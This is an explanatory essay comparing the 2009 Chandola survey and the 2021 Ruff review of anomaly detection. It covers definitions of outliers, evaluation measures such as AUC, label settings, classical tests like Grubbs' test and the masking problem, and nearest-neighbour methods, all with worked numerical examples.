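# Anomaly detection reviews from classical statistics to deep learning: how they teach a concept with no general definition, and what follows for AI systems

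## What are the two reviews, and what must a reader know first?

Anomaly detection means finding data that depart from what is normal. Banks use it to catch fraud, network operators to catch intruders, manufacturers to find faulty parts and physicians to find signs of disease. Statisticians wrote about "discordant observations" as early as the 19th century. Most current methods come from statistics and machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn rules from data.

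Card fraud detection is a standard example of anomaly detection. *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, describes five layers of control that a bank typically uses. Checks at the payment terminal and fixed blocking rules stop some payments within milliseconds. Scoring rules and a model built from past data then flag suspicious payments among the rest, and investigators review the alerts. Fraud is a tiny share of payments. In the European Economic Area, it made up about 0.002% of the value of all payments in 2024, including non-card payments, or two cents in every thousand euros, according to a joint report by the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank. The bank therefore has many examples of ordinary spending but few of fraud, and the next fraud may not resemble earlier ones.

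A bank must also decide what to compare a payment with. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, describe two practices. The bank can keep a profile of each cardholder and flag payments that do not match it, or it can compare a payment with others made at the same geographic location. Suppose a student who usually spends €15 at a time buys a €900 watch in a street of jewellers. The payment stands out against the student's own history but not against the other payments in that street, so whether it counts as an anomaly depends on which comparison the bank uses.

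### The two texts

Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar were computer scientists at the University of Minnesota. Their 58-page article, here called the 2009 survey, appeared in July 2009 in *ACM Computing Surveys*, a journal that publishes long overviews for computer scientists outside the specialty concerned. Most earlier surveys had covered only one application or research area. The three wanted to give a structured overview of the whole field, so that readers could apply a technique from one area in another it was not intended for. They grouped the techniques by research tradition, such as statistics, clustering or information theory, and stated the assumption each tradition uses to separate normal from anomalous data. A reader with a practical problem can then check whether the assumption holds for that problem.

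The text grew out of *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2007), a technical report issued at Minnesota in August 2007. That version has 72 pages and includes a section on techniques for detecting collective anomalies, which are groups of related observations that are unusual together though each may be ordinary alone. The journal version defines collective anomalies but refers readers to the longer report for the techniques. Before the journal published the survey, its authors and two co-presenters taught the material in a conference tutorial in Antwerp in September 2008. The slides, *Data Mining for Anomaly Detection* (Lazarevic, Banerjee and colleagues, 2008), use the survey's classification of techniques. The survey has since become one of the most cited texts in the field, with 10,531 citations in Scopus according to the University at Buffalo's page for *Anomaly detection*.

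The second review is newer and much more mathematical, and it covers a narrower choice of methods. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, by Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, took up 40 pages of the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, an engineering journal, in May 2021. By then researchers had built many detectors on neural networks, and recent surveys covered these separately from the older methods. The 2021 review covers both, with particular attention to kernel methods, a family of techniques from the years before neural networks became dominant. Ruff and colleagues wanted to identify the principles that old and new detectors share, along with assumptions that often go unstated, so that work on each could draw on the other. They also included worked examples and advice for practitioners. They say the review is not meant to be encyclopedic and call it "a slightly biased point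 of view" that draws on their own work, which is worth remembering when reading its comparisons of methods.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

An *observation* is one item of data, here one payment. A *feature* is one property of it, such as the amount or the time since the cardholder last used the card. These terms vary widely between fields. Chandola and colleagues use "instance" and "attribute", and list ten other names for an instance, including record, point, case and sample.

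*Probability density* describes how concentrated observations are around a value. If 20% of a cardholder's payments fall between €10 and €20, and 0.1% between €1,000 and €2,000, the average density is 0.02 per euro in the lower range (0.20 divided by 10) and 0.000001 per euro in the upper one (0.001 divided by 1,000). A detector can turn these densities into an *anomaly score*, which is higher for more anomalous observations, by taking the negative logarithm. With base-10 logarithms, a payment in the lower range scores about 1.7 and one in the upper range scores 6. The logarithm makes the numbers manageable without changing how the payments rank. Many detectors compute scores in other ways, for instance from the distance to similar observations.

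A score alone does not raise an alarm. For that the bank needs a *threshold*, the score above which it flags a payment. Take five payments. Two are fraudulent, with scores of 9 and 4, and three are honest, with scores of 6, 2 and 1. With the threshold at 5 the bank flags the payments that scored 9 and 6. It catches one fraud, raises one *false alarm* and commits one *miss*, the fraud that scored 4. *Recall* is the share of true anomalies that the bank flags, here one of two. The *false alarm rate* is the share of normal observations that it flags, here one of three. Moving the threshold changes both:

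| Threshold | Scores flagged | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 9 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 9, 6 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 9, 6, 4 | 100% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 9, 6, 4, 2 | 100% | 67% |
| 0 | all | 100% | 100% |

Researchers often want to judge a detector before anyone has chosen a threshold. They plot recall against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, which gives the ROC curve, and measure the area under it, the *AUC*. The AUC is also the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal observation. For the five payments it is five sixths, or 83%. Pairing each of the two frauds with each of the three honest payments gives six pairs, and the fraud scores higher in all of them except the one that pairs the fraud at 4 with the honest payment at 6. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 50%, however rare the anomalies are, and Ruff and colleagues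 give this as one reason why the AUC is the most common measure in the field.

Accuracy, the share of all observations that a detector classifies correctly, is useless here. Lazarevic and colleagues showed why with network traffic that is 99.9% normal and 0.1% intrusions. A program that labels all of this traffic normal is 99.9% accurate but detects no intrusions.

Rarity can also make seemingly better measures misleading. Suppose that 100 payments in 100,000 are fraudulent and that the bank's detector has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It flags 80 frauds and 999 honest payments, so its *precision*, the share of alarms that are genuine, is about 7%. The ROC curve doesn't show precision, so a detector can have an excellent AUC even when most of its alarms are false. Ruff and colleagues warn that the AUC can be too optimistic when anomalies are very rare. They recommend also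 reporting the area under a second curve, which plots precision against recall, unless the application clearly favours one of the two measures. A drawback of the second area is that its value for random guessing equals the share of anomalies in the test data, so this baseline differs between applications.

When the use is known, a more specific measure is better than either. If a fixed team of analysts can check, say, 50 alerts a day, the measure should be how many of the 50 highest-scoring alerts are frauds. If a card company blocks cards automatically, each false alarm angers a customer, so the company should set a limit on false alarms and catch as many frauds as it can within that limit. Both examples come from Ruff and colleagues, and the best detector may differ between them.

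### Feature maps and neural networks

Detectors seldom work on raw data. A *feature map* is the function that turns raw data into the quantities a detector uses. For the student's watch, a simple map might take the payment record and return two numbers: the amount divided by the student's usual amount, which is 60, and the hours since the last payment. An analyst who knows the business can write such a map by hand. It is hard to write one by hand for a photograph, because the raw data are the brightness values of perhaps a million pixels and no single pixel has much to do with whether the picture shows a damaged part.

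Kernel methods are one way to avoid this problem. A *kernel* is a function that takes two observations and returns a number for their similarity. The widely used Gaussian kernel returns 1 for identical observations and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. Every suitable kernel k has a feature map φ for which k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, where the brackets denote the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. A program can therefore work with the mapped data using only the kernel, without computing φ. The user still has to choose the kernel beforehand.

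In a *neural network*, training produces the feature map. The network is a sequence of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The 2021 review calls methods with a fixed feature map *shallow* and methods whose feature map is a trained network of many layers *deep*.

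In ordinary image recognition, each training picture comes with the right answer, so it is clear which error training should reduce. In anomaly detection the right answers are mostly missing, and Ruff and colleagues note that it is much less clear what the network should learn.

### Labels, and a clash of terms

A *label* marks an observation as normal or anomalous. Good labels are expensive because an expert usually has to supply them by hand, and labels for anomalies are the hardest to get. Chandola and colleagues note that in air traffic safety, an anomalous example may be a catastrophe. Both reviews distinguish three settings by which labels are available, and both call them supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised, but they don't mean the same things by these names.

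| Data available for training | Name in Chandola and colleagues | Name in Ruff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Every example has a label, normal or anomalous | supervised | supervised |
| Only examples labelled as normal | semi-supervised | in effect unsupervised |
| Mostly unlabelled data, plus a few labelled examples | not among their three settings | semi-supervised |
| Only unlabelled data, presumably mostly normal | unsupervised | unsupervised |

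The supervised setting causes the least trouble because, if the labelled anomalies represent all anomalies, the task is ordinary classification into two groups. Chandola and colleagues leave supervised techniques out of their survey, and Ruff and colleagues consider the setting the least common in practice.

The two reviews use "semi-supervised" to mean different things. In the 2009 survey, as in the 2008 tutorial, it means training on normal examples only. The survey gives the example of fault detection in spacecraft, where engineers can record normal operation but can hardly model every possible accident. Ruff and colleagues use the word for training on a large body of unlabelled data with a small number of labelled examples, some of which may be anomalies, such as a bank's payment records with a few hundred confirmed frauds. They cite the 2009 survey for the older usage and call it "confusing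 terminology". They argue that people can rarely be confident that all their training data are normal. Usually people only assume that most of the data are, and a detector for that situation looks much like an unsupervised one.

Part of this is a disagreement about fact. Chandola and colleagues report that labelled normal data are usually available in intrusion detection, and that in medicine the labelled records typically belong to healthy patients. The right description depends on the application. A hospital can examine a volunteer thoroughly before recording the person as healthy, but a bank can hardly confirm that every payment in last year's records was legitimate, because some cardholders never notice a fraud. The meaning of "unsupervised" has also shifted a little. In the 2009 description, unsupervised techniques need no training data because they look for anomalies within the data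 being tested, while Ruff and colleagues usually mean a model that learns from unlabelled data and then scores new observations. When a paper reports that a semi-supervised detector beat an unsupervised one, it helps to know whether the semi-supervised detector saw any real anomalies in training.

Most problems lack a complete set of labelled examples that could stand in for a definition of an anomaly. Anything that is not normal is an anomaly, and a new kind of fraud has no labelled examples when it first appears. So the designer has to decide what is normal and how far from normal is too far, and the student's watch shows that two sensible choices can give opposite verdicts. At the end of their survey, Chandola and colleagues regretted that research had gone forward without "a unified notion of anomalies", which made a theoretical understanding very difficult. Twelve years later Ruff and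 colleagues defined anomalies in terms of probability, but their definition still needs a notion of normality for each task. How, then, does one teach a concept that has no general definition, and build a detector for it?

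## Why is there no single definition of an anomaly?

The oldest definitions come from people who measured one thing several times and wanted to average the results. Suppose an astronomer takes ten readings of a star's position and one lies far from the other nine. A bad reading can ruin the average, but an astronomer who drops readings at will can get almost any average. In *Rejection of Outliers*, Anscombe (1960) recounts that the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel said in 1838 that he had never rejected an observation merely because it lay far from the rest. Others wanted a rule for rejection, so they had to define what made a reading suspect.

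### Models, mechanisms and suspicions

Edgeworth's *On Discordant Observations* (1887) defined discordant observations as those that appear to differ "in respect of their law of frequency" from the observations around them. In modern terms, they seem to come from a different probability distribution. Edgeworth thought the right way to treat an odd reading depended on its cause, and he used random digits to show why.

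In his simplest case, each number is the sum of ten random digits, so it should lie near 45, and the only possible mistake is to add or subtract 100. One of his series runs 45, 23, 31, 50, 42, 45, 136. The 136 must be a mistake, because ten digits cannot add up to more than 90. The 23 is certainly genuine, although the odds against it were about 100 to 1. He then changed the possible mistake to occasionally recording the sum or difference of two such numbers. Under that assumption a 73 is doubtful, since it could be one unusually high sum or two low ones added together. In the last variation, each number is ten times the average of some random digits, but some averages rest on a hundred digits and others on one. Two of the seven numbers were 100, and both rested on a single digit. Both are genuine but imprecise, so it makes sense to keep them and give them little weight.

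Anscombe, with the collaboration of Irwin Guttman, defined an outlier more plainly as an observation with an abnormally large residual, which is the gap between a reading and the value a fitted model gives for it. He used "spurious" for readings spoiled by a gross error, and noted that one can usually only guess whether a reading is spurious. Chandola and colleagues credit Anscombe and Guttman with a broader statement, that an anomaly is suspect because it is "not generated by the stochastic model assumed". A stochastic model describes how chance produces the data. Both definitions require choosing a model before calling a reading an outlier.

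Even with a model chosen, someone must decide how large a residual justifies rejecting a reading, and the rules that Anscombe reviewed differed greatly on this. In samples of ten good readings, the 19th-century rules of Benjamin Peirce and William Chauvenet reject about one reading in 20. The rules of most statisticians in 1960 rejected about one in 200, and a rule from 1884 about one in 1,000. Anscombe complained that nobody had explained the 1960 rate. He proposed treating a rejection rule as fire insurance, where the premium is the precision lost when all the readings are good and the benefit is protection when one is bad. If a chemist has many readings, knows their spread and accepts a 2% increase in the variance of the estimate, the rule rejects readings more than about 3.1 standard deviations from the mean. (The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the mean, and the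 variance is its square.) With only three readings and an unknown spread, accepting the same increase gives almost no protection. The rule then rejects a reading only if it is more than 82 times as far from the middle reading as the remaining one is, which Anscombe called "utterly useless and absurd".

In *Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples* (1974), Frank Grubbs, a statistician at a US Army laboratory, defined an outlier by its appearance, as an observation that "appears to deviate markedly" from the rest of its sample. It may be an extreme result of ordinary variation, in which case the experimenter should keep it, or the result of an error, in which case the experimenter should look for the cause. Grubbs offered tests to help decide between the two, and applied them to ten measurements of the force, in pounds, that breaks a copper wire: 568, 570, 570, 570, 572, 572,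 572, 578, 584 and 596. The mean is 575.2 and the standard deviation 8.70, so the highest value lies 2.39 standard deviations above the mean. In a sample of ten, this would happen by chance only slightly more than 1% of the time, so the test marks 596 as an outlier at the usual 5% level. A quicker test divides the gap between the two highest values, 12, by the distance from the highest value to the second lowest, 26. The ratio is 0.462, just under the limit of 0.477, so by this test 596 is not an outlier. Grubbs preferred the first test, but both assume that good readings follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that if they do not, the first test may detect the departure from that curve rather than an outlier.

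Hawkins (1980) defines an outlier as an observation so far from the rest of the data that one begins to suspect "a different mechanism" produced it. According to Foorthuis (2020), in *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies*, the statisticians Vic Barnett and Toby Lewis similarly distinguished extreme but genuine members of a population from contaminants, which come from a different distribution. This distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply, because, as Foorthuis notes, one usually cannot find out the true cause of an odd observation. Edgeworth's 73, for example, looks the same in either case.

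Suspicion is not a much better basis for a definition, because it depends on what the observer knows and how many observations they have looked through. In another of Edgeworth's examples, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan had implied that the shortage of sevens among the first 608 digits of π was not due to chance. The chance of so large a deviation is about 1 in 46 for a digit named in advance. But De Morgan had picked the digit that deviated most, and the chance that at least one of the ten digits deviates that far is about 1 in 5.

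### Drawing a region around normal behaviour

Chandola and colleagues list six obstacles to the seemingly simple approach of defining a region of normal behaviour and calling everything outside it an anomaly. The region has to include every kind of normal behaviour, which for a cardholder would include holidays, a new refrigerator and an emergency vet bill. The edge of the region is seldom sharp. Normal behaviour also changes, so last year's region may not fit next year's spending. People with bad intentions adapt, and a thief who knows that the bank flags large payments will make small ones. Noise in the data often resembles the anomalies. Labelled examples, which could show whether the region is in the right place, are scarce.

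These obstacles make the region hard to find or keep up to date, and they would remain even if everyone agreed on what an anomaly was. The remaining obstacle is that what counts as an anomaly differs between applications. Chandola and colleagues note that a small fluctuation in body temperature may be an anomaly in medicine, while a similar fluctuation in a share price may be normal in the stock market, so one cannot simply apply a technique from one field to the other.

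Part of this contrast comes from the units. A two-degree Celsius rise in body temperature is a fever and a 2% rise in a share price is ordinary, but a healthy person's temperature usually varies by less than a degree. Dividing each change by its usual spread, as Grubbs did with the copper wire, makes the fever stand out but not the share price. Someone still has to choose which spread to use. A marathon runner's temperature at the finish is high compared with the same runner's temperature at rest, but ordinary among the other finishers. A doctor looking for infection would want a different comparison from one looking for heatstroke.

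### Anomalies, noise, outliers and novelties

Chandola and colleagues make the analyst's purpose explicit in their 2009 survey. They write that anomalies have many causes, from fraud to the breakdown of a machine, but that all of these causes are "interesting to the analyst". Noise is data that the analyst does not care about and that gets in the way. The analyst can remove it or use methods on which it has little effect, such as taking the median instead of the mean. The same record may be noise to one person and an anomaly to another. Ruff and colleagues use the example of a cancer patient who lives far longer than the others. A statistician who wants a typical survival time may set that record aside, while a researcher looking for better treatments may study only that record.

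Edgeworth had already seen that the choice of method depends on its purpose, such as whether the person calculating wants to be right as often as possible or to avoid serious errors. But he and Anscombe both wanted a good estimate, and they saw odd readings as a threat to it. Foorthuis traces this attitude back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1777. Some statisticians found outliers interesting in themselves, but anomalies did not become important as signs of computer intrusions and other misconduct until the end of the 1980s.

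If the definition of an anomaly includes interest, a program cannot apply it from the data alone. A cardholder's first purchase of a cello differs from every earlier payment, but the bank may have no interest in it. The bank does care a great deal about fraud that imitates the cardholder's habits, even though such fraud hardly deviates from them. Chandola and colleagues define anomalies as patterns that do not conform to normal behaviour and then call their relevance a key feature of the field, but nonconformity and relevance only partly overlap. In practice, the analyst has to increase the overlap by choosing what to measure and which alerts to pursue.

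The survey distinguishes novelties from anomalies by what happens after detection. A new topic in an online discussion group at first differs from all earlier discussion. Once the analyst has noticed it, the topic typically becomes part of the model of normal discussion, and later messages about it raise no alarm.

Ruff and colleagues report a different distinction, which some researchers draw by origin. They illustrate it with a normal distribution of the data that consists of cats:

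| Term | Where the observation comes from | Example | What people usually do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | a different distribution | a dog | study it |
| Outlier | the normal distribution, but a rare part of it | a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat | remove it as noise or error |
| Novelty | a new part of a normal distribution that is changing | a new breed of cat | update the model |

After drawing this distinction, Ruff and colleagues drop it and call all three anomalies, because all three lie where the normal distribution has low probability and the methods for finding them are essentially the same. This is sensible for building a detector. If the dog and the LaPerm get the same score, no threshold will separate them, and deciding which is which takes further information, such as a look at the picture. But the distinction matters when someone has to act on the alert. Deleting the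 LaPerm from the training data, for instance, would make the detector more likely to flag the next one. A reader who moves between papers also needs to check each one's vocabulary, because "outlier" may mean a reading to throw away in one and the object of the search in another.

### Types of anomaly

Both reviews also divide anomalies by how they deviate. A *point anomaly* is a single observation that is unusual compared with the rest of the data. If a bank records only the amounts of a person's payments, a payment far above their usual range is a point anomaly. Most research concerns this type, although Chandola and colleagues found that the interesting anomalies in most applications are more complex.

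A *contextual anomaly* is unusual only in its context. To look for one, the analyst separates the features that set the context, such as the date or place, from those that describe behaviour. The 2009 survey gives the example of a place where a temperature of 35°F (about 2°C) is normal in winter but anomalous in summer. Its other example is a person who spends $100 a week on shopping, except in Christmas week, when they spend $1,000. A $1,000 week in July is a contextual anomaly. The amount would hardly stand out without the date, because it occurs every Christmas, but this person has never spent that much in July before. In the notation of Ruff and colleagues, the detector must use the conditional density p⁺(x | t), the density of spending x given the time t, instead of the overall density p⁺(x).

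Whether something counts as a contextual anomaly depends partly on how the data is turned into features. If the bank divides each week's spending by the person's usual spending for that week of the year, the result is 1 at Christmas and 10 in July, and the July bill becomes an ordinary point anomaly. To use this ratio, the analyst has to know beforehand that the time of year matters. Chandola and colleagues say that the problem formulation must specify the context, and that the context is hard to define in some applications.

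*Collective anomalies* are groups of data points that are unusual only together. One example in the survey is an electrocardiogram in which a low value lasts too long, though the low value by itself is not an anomaly. Another is a log of computer events that are mostly web and mail traffic but include a buffer overflow (in which a program receives more data than its reserved memory can hold), a remote login by ssh and a file transfer by ftp. Each of these three events also occurs elsewhere in the log without being an anomaly, but together they correspond to a typical attack, in which an intruder breaks in from another machine and copies data out. The survey's explanation lists them in the order buffer-overflow, ssh, ftp, but in the printed log ssh comes first. This may confuse a student, because the order of events can be what makes a sequence suspicious.

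A detector that scores one event at a time cannot find this attack. Finding it requires the joint distribution, which gives the probability of whole sequences. Collective anomalies therefore exist only where observations are related, for example by time, place or links in a network. Someone must also decide which observations belong together. A window of three events might catch the intruder above, but not one who waits a day between steps.

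Ruff and colleagues add a distinction between *sensory* and *semantic* anomalies that became important with neural networks. A sensory anomaly deviates in low-level detail, such as a cut in the weave of a carpet or a typo in a word. A semantic anomaly deviates in meaning, such as a news article posted under the wrong topic or a dog among cats. In their illustration, the dog and one of the cats are both white. A detector that measures distance between pixels would get this case wrong, because the white cat is closer to the dog than to the other cats by that measure.

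In their explanation, two sets of hidden variables generate such a picture. One is the concept, here the kind of animal, and the other covers things that vary within a concept, such as size, shape and orientation. A semantic anomaly has the wrong concept, but the pixels show concept and variation mixed together. The detector needs features that separate them, such as whiskers and slit pupils, and Ruff and colleagues call these inherently difficult to learn without labels. The pictures alone are also not enough to determine which concept counts. If all the normal pictures happen to show white cats, a white dog is unusual for its species and a black cat for its color, so somebody has to say whether the collection is about cats or about white animals.

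### A general typology

Foorthuis found that researchers often call definitions of an anomaly vague and dependent on the application, and that their classifications mostly lacked a principle. Of 22 earlier classifications by others that he tabulated, 19 had no explicit dimensions for dividing the cases. He also objected to types that depend on an analyst's choices, such as the choice of context, or on unknown causes, such as whether a value is a contaminant. His own typology uses only properties of the dataset. It derives nine basic types from three of them: whether the deviation involves numbers, categories or both; whether it lies in single attributes or in a relationship; and whether it concerns one case or a group.

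| | Numbers | Categories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case, unusual in single attributes | uncommon number | uncommon class | simple mixed data |
| One case, unusual in a relationship | multidimensional numerical | multidimensional categorical | multidimensional mixed data |
| A group of cases | aggregate numerical | aggregate categorical | aggregate mixed data |

A height of 246 cm is an uncommon number for a person. A ten-year-old who is 180 cm tall is a multidimensional numerical anomaly, because the age and height are unusual only in combination. A temperature that is too high for winter is also a multidimensional anomaly, and a winter with many such temperatures is an aggregate anomaly. The structure of the data (a time series or a network, for example) and the distribution of its values further divide the nine types into 63 subtypes.

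The typology helps testers compare detectors by giving them a list of cases to try. For example, a program that examines each attribute separately will find the person of 246 cm but miss the tall child. The typology also avoids some of the overlap in the older scheme, in which a point or collective anomaly may also be contextual.

Foorthuis's typology works less well as a definition. He defines an anomaly as a case or group of cases that is in some way unusual and does not fit the general patterns of most of the data. The typology classifies the ways a case can be unusual but sets no threshold for how unusual it must be. He deliberately gives no formulas, partly because a formal description might exclude some variations. In a footnote, he concedes that the distribution of the data could arguably be enough to describe anomalies, but replies that this would defeat his purpose of giving concrete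 insight into the types. Semantic anomalies fit the approach badly because, as he grants, the high-level features behind them are generally hard to determine without prior theory, rules or labelled examples, which come from outside the dataset.

His strongest claim is that the anomalies he describes are "universally deviant, regardless of the given problem". That is hard to reconcile with his own observation that a case can be deviant in one set of attributes and normal in another. He also assumes that the analyst starts from an unaltered dataset, since rescaling the values or taking logarithms can change which anomalies are present. But someone chose that dataset and its attributes, usually with a problem in mind. The ten-year-old who is 180 cm tall is an anomaly in the records of an ordinary school, but may fit the general pattern at a clinic for children who grow too fast.

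## How does the 2009 survey teach detection without a definition?

Chandola and colleagues define anomalies only loosely, so they teach detection mostly through the assumptions they state for six families of techniques. Each assumption serves as a definition only within its family. In one family an anomaly is a point far from its neighbours, and in another it is a point with low probability. It is easier to judge whether such an assumption fits a dataset than to define an anomaly in general.

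Chandola and colleagues present all six families in the same way. They state the family's assumption, describe a basic technique, present the published techniques as variants of it, and then discuss how much computation the techniques need and list their advantages and disadvantages. Earlier surveys had covered four of the families, and Chandola and colleagues added the information-theoretic and spectral ones. Before discussing any technique, they also describe what counts as an anomaly in different areas of application. In mobile phone fraud it is a high volume of calls or calls to unlikely destinations, and in a collection of news stories it is a new topic.

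| Family | Assumption | Basic technique |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | From the given features, a program can learn to tell normal from anomalous data | Learn the normal class or classes and flag whatever fits none of them |
| Nearest neighbour | Normal observations lie in dense neighbourhoods, anomalies far from their closest neighbours | Score each observation by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour |
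| Clustering, first version | Normal observations belong to a cluster, anomalies to none | Flag what a clustering program leaves over |
| Clustering, second version | Normal observations lie close to the nearest cluster centre, anomalies far from it | Score by the distance to the nearest centre |
| Clustering, third version | Normal observations belong to large, dense clusters, anomalies to small or sparse ones | Flag the members of small or sparse clusters |
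| Statistical | Normal observations occur where a stochastic model gives high probability, anomalies where it gives low probability | Fit a model and flag improbable observations |
| Information-theoretic | Anomalies cause irregularities in the information content of the data | Find the few observations whose removal simplifies the data most |
| Spectral | The data fit into a space with fewer dimensions, where normal and anomalous observations look very different | Find that space and look for anomalies there |

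Some of these assumptions are much more useful than others. A bank can measure whether ordinary payments have close neighbours. But accepting the classification or spectral assumption comes close to assuming that the method will work, and nobody can check either assumption in advance without examples of anomalies.

### Classical tests

Statistical methods are the oldest, and the simplest is the *three-sigma rule* from industrial quality control. It flags any value x more than three standard deviations from the mean (|x − μ| > 3σ). In Gaussian data, 99.7% of values lie within these limits.

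The *box plot rule* uses quartiles instead. About a quarter of the values lie below the lower quartile, Q1, and about a quarter above the upper quartile, Q3. The distance between the two is the interquartile range, IQR. The rule flags values below Q1 − 1.5 × IQR or above Q3 + 1.5 × IQR.

Grubbs' test, which picked out the strongest copper wire in the previous section, starts from the *z-score*, z = |x − x̄| / s, where x̄ is the sample mean and s the sample standard deviation. The tester computes z for the most extreme of the N values and flags that value if

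z > ((N − 1) / √N) × √( t² / (N − 2 + t²) ).

Here t is a critical value from Student's t distribution, a bell-shaped curve that allows for the uncertainty of a standard deviation estimated from few data. The tester looks it up for N − 2 degrees of freedom and a significance level of α/(2N), where α is the overall level, usually 5%. Dividing by N corrects for having picked the most extreme of N values, a correction De Morgan failed to make with the digits of π. Dividing by 2 accounts for the fact that the value could be extreme in either direction.

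Suppose a commuter records bus journey times in minutes on eight days: 10, 11, 9, 10, 12, 11, 10 and 25. The mean is 12.25 and the standard deviation is 5.23, so the last journey has a z-score of 2.44. Grubbs' test flags the 25 because its z-score exceeds the critical value, which is about 2.13 for eight journeys at the 5% level. The box plot rule also flags it, because the quartiles are 10 and 11.5, which puts the upper limit at 13.75.

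The three-sigma rule cannot flag the 25 in this sample of eight bus journeys. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) point out in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* that no z-score in a sample of n values can exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.47 for eight values. The rule would not flag the journey even if it took 25 hours. The 25 is included in the mean and standard deviation used to judge it, and it raises both. Compared with the other seven journeys alone, it lies about 15 standard deviations above the mean.

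A more extreme case appears in NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, with eight measurements of a uranium isotope. Seven lie between 199 and 203, and the last is 245.57. This last value is 37 standard deviations from the mean of the other seven, yet its z-score in the full sample is only 2.469. Grubbs' test can still flag it because the test's critical value is always below the maximum possible z-score. The three-sigma rule also works if the mean and standard deviation come from a separate record of normal journeys.

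### Masking

If the bus also takes 25 minutes on a ninth day, the standard deviation rises to 6.48 and the z-score of each slow journey falls to 1.75. The critical value for nine journeys is about 2.2, so Grubbs' test misses both. This is called *masking*, because each anomaly inflates the mean and standard deviation and makes the other harder to detect. The box plot rule still catches both journeys, because the upper quartile rises only to 12 and the limit to 15. With a third slow journey, the upper quartile rises to 25 and the limit to 47.5, so the box plot rule misses all three.

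Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend a modified z-score that resists masking. The score is 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD, where the MAD is the median distance of the values from their median. The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data are Gaussian. They label a value as an outlier if the absolute value of its score exceeds 3.5. The two medians remain useful even when nearly half of the values are wildly wrong.

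| Rule | One journey of 25 minutes | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma | misses it (z = 2.44) | misses both (z = 1.75) | misses all (z = 1.44) |
| Grubbs' test | flags it | misses both | misses all |
| Box plot | flags it (limit 13.75) | flags both (limit 15) | misses all (limit 47.5) |
| Modified z-score | flags it (19.6) | flags both (9.4) | flags all (9.4) |

Masking can stop Grubbs' test at the first step, even if the plan is to repeat it after removing each outlier. The *generalized extreme Studentized deviate test* continues even when a step's result is not significant. The tester sets an upper bound on the number of outliers and runs that many steps. Each step compares the z-score of the most extreme remaining value with a critical value for that step, then removes the value. The number of outliers is the number of the last step at which the z-score exceeds its critical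 value. NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test* applies this to 54 numbers, of which the three highest are 5.34, 5.42 and 6.01. At the 5% level, the z-score is below the critical value at the first step (3.12 against 3.16) and the second (2.94 against 3.15), but above it at the third (3.18 against 3.14). The test therefore finds three outliers, where repeated Grubbs' tests would have found none. The opposite mistake, *swamping*, can occur when someone tests for exactly two outliers and there is only one, because the test may declare both values outliers.

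Chandola and colleagues do not discuss masking where they present these tests. They warn that anomalies in the training data can distort a fitted regression, and they say statistical techniques can be used without labels if the estimation is robust. They also call the box plot rule equivalent to the three-sigma rule for Gaussian data, because its limits enclose 99.3% of observations. This is only roughly right, since the box plot rule flags 0.7% of Gaussian values and the three-sigma rule flags 0.3%. The rules differ more in small samples. The three-sigma rule can never flag anything in a sample of ten, but according to Iglewicz and Hoaglin, the box plot rule flags at least one value in 19.8% of clean Gaussian samples of that size and in 52.3% of clean samples of 100. They suggest using the box plot to pick out values for investigation and advise against declaring a value defective on this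 evidence alone.

### Several features at once

Testing each feature separately misses unusual combinations. A common remedy is the *Mahalanobis distance* D, which takes into account how features vary together:

D² = (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄).

Here x is the list of an observation's features, x̄ is the list of their means, and S is the covariance matrix, which holds each feature's variance and how strongly each pair of features varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, S⁻¹, shrinks distances in directions where the data vary a lot and stretches them where the data vary little. In the variant Chandola and colleagues describe, the tester then applies Grubbs' test to D as if it were a single measurement.

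If the correlation between adults' heights and weights is 0.8, a person two standard deviations above average in both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the mean. Someone equally tall but two standard deviations lighter than average has a distance of 6.3. Measured in standard deviations, both are the same ordinary distance from the mean, 2.8, and separate tests of height and weight would treat them alike.

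These methods all assume that the data follow a known distribution, usually a Gaussian, and Chandola and colleagues warn that this assumption often fails when real data have many features. Histograms avoid it. The analyst divides a feature's range into bins, counts the normal observations in each, and flags new observations that land in empty or rare bins. Bins that are too narrow cause false alarms, while bins that are too wide hide anomalies. The survey describes the height of the bin as the anomaly score, but tall bins hold common values, so the score has to fall as the height rises. Using a separate histogram for each feature would again miss the tall, light person.

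Other statistical techniques combine several distributions. A mixture of Gaussians can model normal data that has more than one centre. Eskin's 2000 technique also gives the anomalies a distribution. It models the whole dataset as D = λA + (1 − λ)M, where M is the distribution of normal data, A is the distribution of anomalies and λ is the assumed chance that an observation is an anomaly. It learns M from the data but assumes that A is uniform, so anomalies are equally likely to appear anywhere. It starts with every observation in M and scores each one by how much the distributions change when that observation is moved to A.

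### Neighbours and local density

Nearest-neighbour techniques need a measure of distance but no model of the distribution. The basic score is a point's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. On the nine bus journeys, k = 1 misses both 25-minute journeys. Each is the other's nearest neighbour at distance 0, so both get the lowest possible score, which is another form of masking. With k = 2, each scores 13 and no other journey scores more than 1. To catch a group of m nearly identical anomalies, k has to be at least m, because each anomaly has m − 1 close neighbours in the group.

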